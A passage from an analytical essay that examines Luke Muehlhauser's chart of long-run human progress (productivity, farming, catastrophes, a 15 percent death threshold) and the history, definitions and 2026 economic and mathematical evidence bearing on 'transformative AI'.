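where α measures how much wages fall when more people work the same land. Given α, wages and population, one can solve for productivity.

In 1630, England's population and real wages were both almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which could not have happened if productivity had grown much in between. Repeated plagues cut the population in half between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially, but wages fell again as the population recovered. During the seventeenth century, wages began to rise along with population, so something other than a shortage of workers must have been raising them.

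Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew about 2 percent a decade until 1800 and about 5 percent a decade between 1810 and 1860. So growth began well over a century before the Industrial Revolution, though its rate later more than doubled. Their model produces a much larger break in 1810 if it doesn't account for how the spread of steam power made land less important in production.

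Other researchers disagree. Broadberry and colleagues find slow growth in British income per person from 1270 onward, while Clark's series shows English productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. I find the 1600 date more convincing than Clark's result, which Clark said would imply "quite inexplicable fluctuations" if it was not due to measurement error. But England was unusual, and these findings don't show when the change happened for the world as a whole.

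The paper also finds that the Malthusian mechanism worked slowly. Doubling real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, so wages could stay well above subsistence for centuries. The mechanism is therefore a weaker reason to assume that living standards were flat where good data are missing.

Some aspects of well-being also improved before industrialization. Karnofsky notes in *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?* that recorded homicide rates in Europe fell steeply from about 1300, when the records begin, although larger wars and atrocities may have offset this.

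### The agricultural revolution

Muehlhauser considers the adoption of farming the best candidate for a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. He leaves it out because it happened before recorded history and we have so little data on how well people lived then. His conclusion therefore depends partly on his starting date. In Hanson's model, farming sped up growth about 250-fold and industry about 140-fold, so a chart of growth rates that began early enough would show two great changes.

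Karnofsky argues, though, that farming may have made life worse for the average person. Nomadic foragers tend to have little formal hierarchy, while in settled societies, which farming made far more common, some people hold much more power and wealth. All the accounts he found of slavery among hunter-gatherers concern settled groups, especially on the Northwest Coast of North America, and most early farming states seem to have had slaves. He also thinks violent death rates were perhaps twice as high in settled societies as among nomadic foragers.

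Karnofsky looked for benefits that might make up for this and found no clear ones. Child mortality seems to have been about the same before farming and long after it began. He estimates men's average height before farming at 1.60 to 1.68 meters, compared with roughly 1.64 to 1.69 meters for Europeans in later periods. Modern hunter-gatherers live about 35 years on average, much like Swedes in the eighteenth century.

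Karnofsky says repeatedly that all of this is uncertain. Modern foragers may not resemble ancient ones, and some archaeological estimates put prehistoric life expectancy closer to 20 years. If those estimates are right, health may have improved slowly throughout history, and farming would look better. Nobody knows how many people were nomadic either. Karnofsky guesses between half and all of them, and uses 75 percent. In his chart of quality of life over time, he treats the nomadic way of life as equivalent to a fourfold increase in income, a figure he calls "somewhat arbitrary." The chart's dip at the start of farming therefore illustrates his view but adds no evidence for it.

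I think a decline is only moderately more likely than not. If it happened, one of the two largest economic changes in the human past increased what humanity could do while making most people's lives worse.

### The deadliest catastrophes

Muehlhauser also looked for sudden changes for the worse. He listed the deadliest events in recorded history that lasted no more than about three decades and estimated the share of the world's population that each one killed. The Black Death comes first at 9.7 percent, just ahead of Genghis Khan's conquests at 9.5 percent. The An Lushan Rebellion in eighth-century China killed about 5.6 percent. The Second World War killed the most people by his estimate, but they made up 2.9 percent of the world's population. The First World War and the 1918 flu together killed 4.1 percent, and the flu caused most of those deaths.

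Muehlhauser started from Matthew White's book on historical atrocities for the death tolls of wars and massacres, but he had to estimate those of pandemics himself. Wikipedia gave 75 to 200 million deaths for the Black Death. He traced the higher figure through the academic literature to a 1988 *National Geographic* article about fleas, which gave it as the total for three separate pandemics and cited no source.

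His own estimate combines two extremes:

- The low figure is 20.9 million. It assumes that a quarter of Europe's 75 million people died, along with about 2 million people in the Middle East and North Africa and almost nobody in Asia.
- The high figure is 68.0 million. It assumes that 60 percent of 80 million Europeans died, along with about 5 million people in the Middle East and North Africa and 15 million in Asia, for which he knows of no direct evidence.

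He then took the geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers multiplied together:

√(20.9 million × 68.0 million) ≈ 37.7 million

The middle figure is 1.8 times the low one, and the high figure is 1.8 times the middle one. This is a sensible way to choose a middle value when estimates differ by a multiple, but "9.7 percent" sounds far more exact than it is. With the same world population, the low figure gives about 5.4 percent and the high figure about 17.5 percent.

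Muehlhauser concludes that none of these events had a transformative effect, or even a lasting effect on world population. He adds that populations typically made up such losses within a few decades, but England's took until about 1600 to recover from the plagues. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that closing even half of such a gap took more than a century. The higher wages that followed the plagues also lasted for generations. They eventually fell back, so Muehlhauser's main point survives, although a temporary effect could last three hundred years.

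### Changes that would not show on a chart

A catastrophe could also have done enormous damage that doesn't show on any curve, because the curve stayed flat when it would otherwise soon have risen greatly. Muehlhauser calls this kind of prevented improvement an "invisible" trajectory change. The fall of the Western Roman Empire is one possible case.

Muehlhauser admits that disasters may have averted earlier industrial revolutions, but he doubts it. He argues that all the other necessary conditions would already have had to be in place, and historians seem to agree that the Industrial Revolution needed several at once. The ancient Greek world had Archimedes' mathematical physics, Heron's working steam engine and a geared device that calculated the phases of the moon, yet it did not industrialize.

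I think this is too strict, because a disaster can also delay the missing conditions. De Long's index grew 0.060 percent a year from 1000 BCE to 150 CE and only 0.007 percent a year from 150 to 800. At the earlier rate it would have reached about 0.43 by 800 (with 1870 set at 1), but De Long estimates that it was 0.31 that year and reached 0.46 only in 1500. Roodman's simulations also suggest that luck could matter a great deal. One simulated economy took off by 3000 BCE, while others had not taken off by 5000 CE. De Long's guesses and Roodman's simulations can't show that a particular disaster held back industry by centuries, but they make the possibility harder to dismiss.

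Some historians have proposed that the Black Death helped bring about the Renaissance, then the Scientific Revolution and finally the Industrial Revolution. Muehlhauser finds this possible but calls it "a very long chain of speculation."

### The 15 percent threshold

How many people would have to die to undo the gains since 1800? Muehlhauser starts from the First World War and the 1918 flu, because disasters in a Malthusian world may be a poor guide to what would happen in a growing modern one. A fast-improving civilization might be easier to derail than a stagnant one. But the double catastrophe of 1914–1919 did not come close to derailing it, so he multiplies its death toll by four:

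4 × 4.1% = 16.4%

He rounds this down to 15 percent, which was about 1.1 billion people when he wrote. Above that level, he would begin to "seriously worry" about a transformative change for the worse.

This number has very little support. Muehlhauser calls the choice somewhat arbitrary and gives no reason for multiplying by four instead of two or ten. The world survived a loss of about 4 percent, which is equally compatible with a breaking point of 5 percent or 50 percent. The starting figure is also uncertain. He assumes that the flu killed 60 million people, while the study he relies on counts 48.8 million from published records and allows for as many as 100 million. With those two figures, four times the combined toll would be about 14 or 25 percent. If his high estimate for the Black Death is right, humanity has already lost more than 15 percent of its people once without lasting harm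 to the measures he charts, though in a very different kind of economy.

Muehlhauser quotes Nick Beckstead, who compares us to someone looking after a sapling without knowing how saplings work. If the sapling has never lost 40 percent of its branches, its caretaker can't be confident that it would still grow tall after losing them. The number of deaths may also be the wrong measure. Muehlhauser notes that much would depend on how the deaths were distributed, and that a global authoritarian regime could bend the curves downward without killing anywhere near a billion people.

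## The Industrial Revolution as a yardstick for transformative AI

Muehlhauser took the word "transformative" from a definition Holden Karnofsky published the year before the essay. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority, and Karnofsky wanted people to know what kind of AI it meant.

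Karnofsky asked what the most significant developments in history were, and whether anything in a given field could compare. He thought nothing could for most of the issues Open Philanthropy worked on. AI seemed different to him because it might outperform people in a wide range of jobs, or speed up science so much that some other world-changing technology arrived early. Two transitions on that scale had already happened in about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300, so he thought it would be a mistake to dismiss another as unprecedented.

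He preferred the new term to "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" because it does not require a machine to match the human mind. A system that could only read scientific papers, propose hypotheses and design experiments might speed up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Since the short definition leaves so much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed one. AI is transformative in this sense if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

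- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of a transition on that scale.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its total wages.
- It is a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

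Only the jobs test could be checked without waiting to see AI's historical impact, because the other two refer to a transition as large as the agricultural or industrial one. The jobs test also concerns ability, so AI could pass it while employers still paid people to do the work. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought AI that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the short one too.

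He used the detailed version for his forecast. He estimated a chance of 10 percent or more that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years (by 2036), and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1 percent or more. He gave little weight to expert surveys because he suspected respondents had answered off the cuff. He relied more on long conversations with three AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were close friends of his, and he warned that they were not a representative sample.

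### How the chart came to illustrate the term

In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) wrote that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. He suspected that this was partly due to talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which sounds similar but usually refers to a much smaller change. To show what Open Philanthropy meant, he reprinted the essay's main chart, which shows the six measures, on the organization's website, with a footnote linking to the caveats. The essay itself had not appeared there.

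Muehlhauser wrote that the transition after the first Industrial Revolution was much larger than the changes from the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the world wars, or the "2nd and 3rd industrial revolutions." The comparison with the later industrial revolutions is the weakest, because it works only if the first one gets credit for nearly everything after 1800. On De Long's technology index, the largest acceleration came around 1870, as steel, electricity and the internal combustion engine spread. The chart is good evidence that the industrial era as a whole was exceptional, but we can't use it to rank the revolutions within that era.

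A footnote clarifies that Muehlhauser saw a decent chance that developments in AI over a few decades would more or less "lock in" effects as large as industrialization's. He was not predicting that the effects themselves would occur in that time. He compared the situation to 1810, when the eventual impact of the Industrial Revolution may already have been essentially guaranteed, although most of it had yet to happen. Another footnote repeats the forecast of at least a 10 percent chance that transformative AI will be developed by 2036.

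So if all six curves look ordinary in 2036, that won't refute the forecast. Karnofsky also based his forecast on a definition that is partly about what AI can do, while the chart beside it shows only what happened to people. Someone could think AI able to do most jobs is fairly likely by 2036 and still doubt that it would change the curves as sharply as industrialization did.

### A cure for cancer on the same scale

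The essay's example of a universal cure for cancer shows how demanding the yardstick is. The cure would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States, whereas world life expectancy has risen by about 36 years since industrialization, nearly 13 times as much. The gain from the cure would even be smaller than the variation in life expectancy before 1800.

The gain would be smaller still outside the United States. Muehlhauser notes that cancer takes about 3,800 years of life per 100,000 people in the United States but about 2,800 worldwide, because people in poorer countries more often die of something else first. He presumes that the economic benefit would be roughly comparable, and that the effect on energy, technology and political freedom might be negligible. By this standard, an AI system that only cured cancer would not be transformative, though it would be one of the great achievements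 of medicine.

Muehlhauser expects AI that automates most human labor to matter vastly more, but he gives no estimate and little argument. Karnofsky supplies part of the argument. A cure for cancer removes one cause of death, whereas labor goes into almost everything people produce, including medical research. If machines could do most of that labor cheaply, they could affect several of the six measures at once. This is a good reason to expect a larger effect, but it doesn't show how much larger the effect would be or whether it would be good for most people. That would depend partly on who owned the machines.

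### Transitions that are harmful or slow

Farming may have lowered average well-being, but Karnofsky includes it as a benchmark because it fundamentally and permanently changed the nature of civilization. AI that greatly increased what humanity could do while making most people worse off would also count as transformative. On Muehlhauser's chart, such a transition might raise income and energy capture while lowering the share of people living in a democracy. He doesn't weight the measures against each other, so the chart would not show whether the change was good overall.

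Purely harmful transitions also count as transformative. Muehlhauser imagines a "reverse industrial revolution" that returns human well-being to its pre-industrial level, or below it, within a century or two. Deaths above his 15 percent threshold might cause one. AI surveillance and weapons, which Karnofsky's detailed definition covers, might cause one in other ways. The curve for war-making capacity, one of the six, would then be misleading, because better autonomous weapons would raise it and look like progress.

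Slow effects are harder to judge. Industrialization took decades to improve most people's lives, so it is reasonable to allow AI a similar lag. But whether an outcome was already locked in depends on what would have happened under other circumstances, which nobody can observe. Muehlhauser says only that the impact of the Industrial Revolution "may have been" guaranteed by 1810. Historians still disagree about what caused it, which makes it difficult for them to say when it became inevitable. People judging AI in 2036 would have even less evidence, because they wouldn't know what came next.

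### Is the definition too vague?

The definition of transformative AI doesn't specify which features of the Industrial Revolution another transition has to match, or how much of the change AI has to cause, so people could disagree about whether a forecast came true.

On some readings of this standard, a critic could conclude that existing software has already helped bring about a transition comparable to the Industrial Revolution. By De Long's estimates, world output more than tripled from 1940 to 1965, more than it grew during the whole of the Industrial Revolution. Growth since then would have been much slower without software, though many other things also contributed.

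Muehlhauser can partly answer this with the chart. He measures the Industrial Revolution by the change in trajectory that followed it, rather than by how much the economy grew between 1760 and 1830. Most of the growth after 1940 continued a rise that had begun long before. But this makes the forecast harder to settle, because it takes a long time to find out whether a change in trajectory will last. Karnofsky conceded in 2016 that even his detailed definition was "far from precise." He meant it to help people judge for themselves whether transformative AI had arrived.

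Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed splitting the term "transformative AI" into levels. They argue that every transformative change is practically irreversible, meaning no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources. They distinguish the levels by how much of life a change affects and how extreme it is.

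| Level | What changes | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative AI | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | The measures of human progress and well-being themselves | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

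Transformative AI, as Open Philanthropy used the term, belongs in the bottom row. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the term without a qualifier for something closer to the smaller change that Muehlhauser was trying to rule out. Their scheme would help two people see that they mean different things, but it wouldn't settle many bets, because it defines the levels by an AI technology's potential effects, and they say that claims about which developments could lead to which level are likely to be highly subjective.

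They also point out that no single technology clearly caused the Industrial Revolution or the agricultural one. AI may be more like a cluster of technologies, so it may be harder to tell whether "AI" caused a transition than the definition suggests.

### Definitions based on economic growth

Economic growth looks like a more objective test. In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever that was profitable. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a research agenda that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal drafted in 2024, mentions a threshold of 30 percent annual growth in real output, a rate at which the economy doubles about every 2.6 years. It cites Tom Davidson's 2021 Open Philanthropy report on explosive growth.

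The Industrial Revolution would not come close to passing the 30 percent test. In De Long's series, average world income grew by about 1.8 percent a year between 1800 and 2000 with the new-goods adjustment, and about 1.1 percent without it. The tenfold test is nearer to the original idea, because it compares accelerations. Income per person grew about 11 times as fast after 1800 as it had between 1300 and 1800 if one accepts the adjustment, but only about 7 times as fast if one doesn't. Whether industrialization itself passes thus depends on a correction that De Long called somewhat arbitrary. (Cotra's test is about total output, so this is only a rough comparison.)

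Cotra's assumption about use prevents slow adoption or restrictive laws from disqualifying a powerful system, but it also means that growth figures alone can't show whether her test has been met. The 30 percent test can be checked against those figures, but it would miss AI whose inevitable effects had not yet arrived.

A slower transformation would fail both tests. Suppose the world economy grew by 1 percent a year for 150 years while AI systems gradually took over most important decisions. Output would end up only about 4.4 times as large, but people might have permanently lost control of their future. A catastrophe that shrank the economy would also fail both tests, though Muehlhauser's sense of "transformative" clearly includes it.

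Another approach is to count the tasks that AI can do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss a proposal by the investor Vinod Khosla to look for AI that can do 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs. They object that the set of human tasks keeps changing, and that machines have probably already taken over more than 80 percent of what people did in 1800. Karnofsky avoided this problem by fixing his list of jobs at 2016, but his test could eventually be about work that few people still do.

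### Current use of the term

Economists have adopted the term "transformative AI" and changed its definition somewhat. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute their definition to Karnofsky but add a condition that his 2016 definition lacks, that the transition would happen over a much shorter period than the earlier revolutions. They don't expect any one statistic to mark a sharp boundary, and suggest following many, including computing power, productivity, wages, interest rates and labor's share of income.

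"Transformative AI" is now also the name of a research field. Economists held a conference on it in September 2025. *Introduction to “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, which opens the resulting volume, compares the change AI might bring with the Industrial Revolution. It focuses on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in virtually all domains, which is closer to the human-level definitions Karnofsky wanted to avoid.

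Coefficient Giving still hosts Muehlhauser's 2019 note, with a warning that the note was written when the organization was called Open Philanthropy and may be partly outdated.

### Mathematics and the economy in 2026

AI has recently done things in mathematics that few people would have expected in 2016. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, solved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. In mid-2025, the headline news had been that AI matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

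The work is also cheap. In October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63 percent of the 372 are full solutions. They estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing.

Nothing similar has happened to the economy. US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). That is fast for a rich country, but the rate also reached 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 before falling to 0.2 percent at the end of that year.

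Some of the growth does come from AI, but mostly from building it. Spending on data centers and their equipment has reached about 2.5 percent of GDP. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model and estimated that this spending has so far raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Adding the effect of higher share prices on spending brings the total to about 0.6 percent.

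These are effects on demand, and they would largely reverse if the building stopped and share prices fell back. A lasting change would have to come from the supply side, with people producing more because they have AI. Furman believes this has begun, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of his simulation.

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, mostly from analysis they completed in June. They find that AI has had only a small effect on overall productivity so far, and that the recent improvement in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The economists still expect large and persistent effects, and think most of the transition lies ahead. They classify AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity,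 which would put it at Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level.

### Why growth figures can't settle the question yet

Growth figures already rule out the most extreme possibility, that the US economy is growing by 30 percent a year. At that rate, output would rise by nearly 7 percent in a quarter, but it rose by 1.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

A smaller acceleration would be much harder to detect. The news agency IANS reported in *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) that the first official estimate for that quarter was an annual rate of 3.4 percent, 0.9 points below the revised figure of 4.3 percent. If AI were adding a full percentage point to annual growth, its effect on one quarter's figure would be about the size of that revision. The effect would be much easier to detect after ten years, when the economy would be about 10 percent larger than it would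 otherwise have been.

Part of the revision came from new data on software prices, which statisticians use to convert spending on software into real investment. De Long faced a more extreme version of this problem when he tried to value goods that did not exist in 1800. GDP is also a poor measure of discoveries, because a proof that took $500 of computing adds about $500 to output, whatever people later do with it. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, but he expects mathematical progress to advance science and technology eventually.

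The history of industrialization is another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from current growth. Without the adjustment for new goods, De Long's estimates show average world income growing barely faster between 1800 and 1850 than in the centuries before. Someone with those figures in 1850 would have seen little sign of a transformation, though Muehlhauser thinks it may have been guaranteed four decades earlier. Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against a transformation from AI. It isn't evidence for one either, since growth would look just as ordinary if AI turned out to matter much less than industry did.

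Karnofsky's detailed definition can be checked sooner, but whether AI meets it is still unclear. Proving theorems is an important part of science, but his science test also requires AI to be able to do all the other work of developing a world-changing technology. Carollo and colleagues find small and somewhat mixed effects on jobs, with some evidence of harm to people early in their careers. But Karnofsky's jobs test depends on what AI could do for what a human worker costs, which employment figures don't measure.
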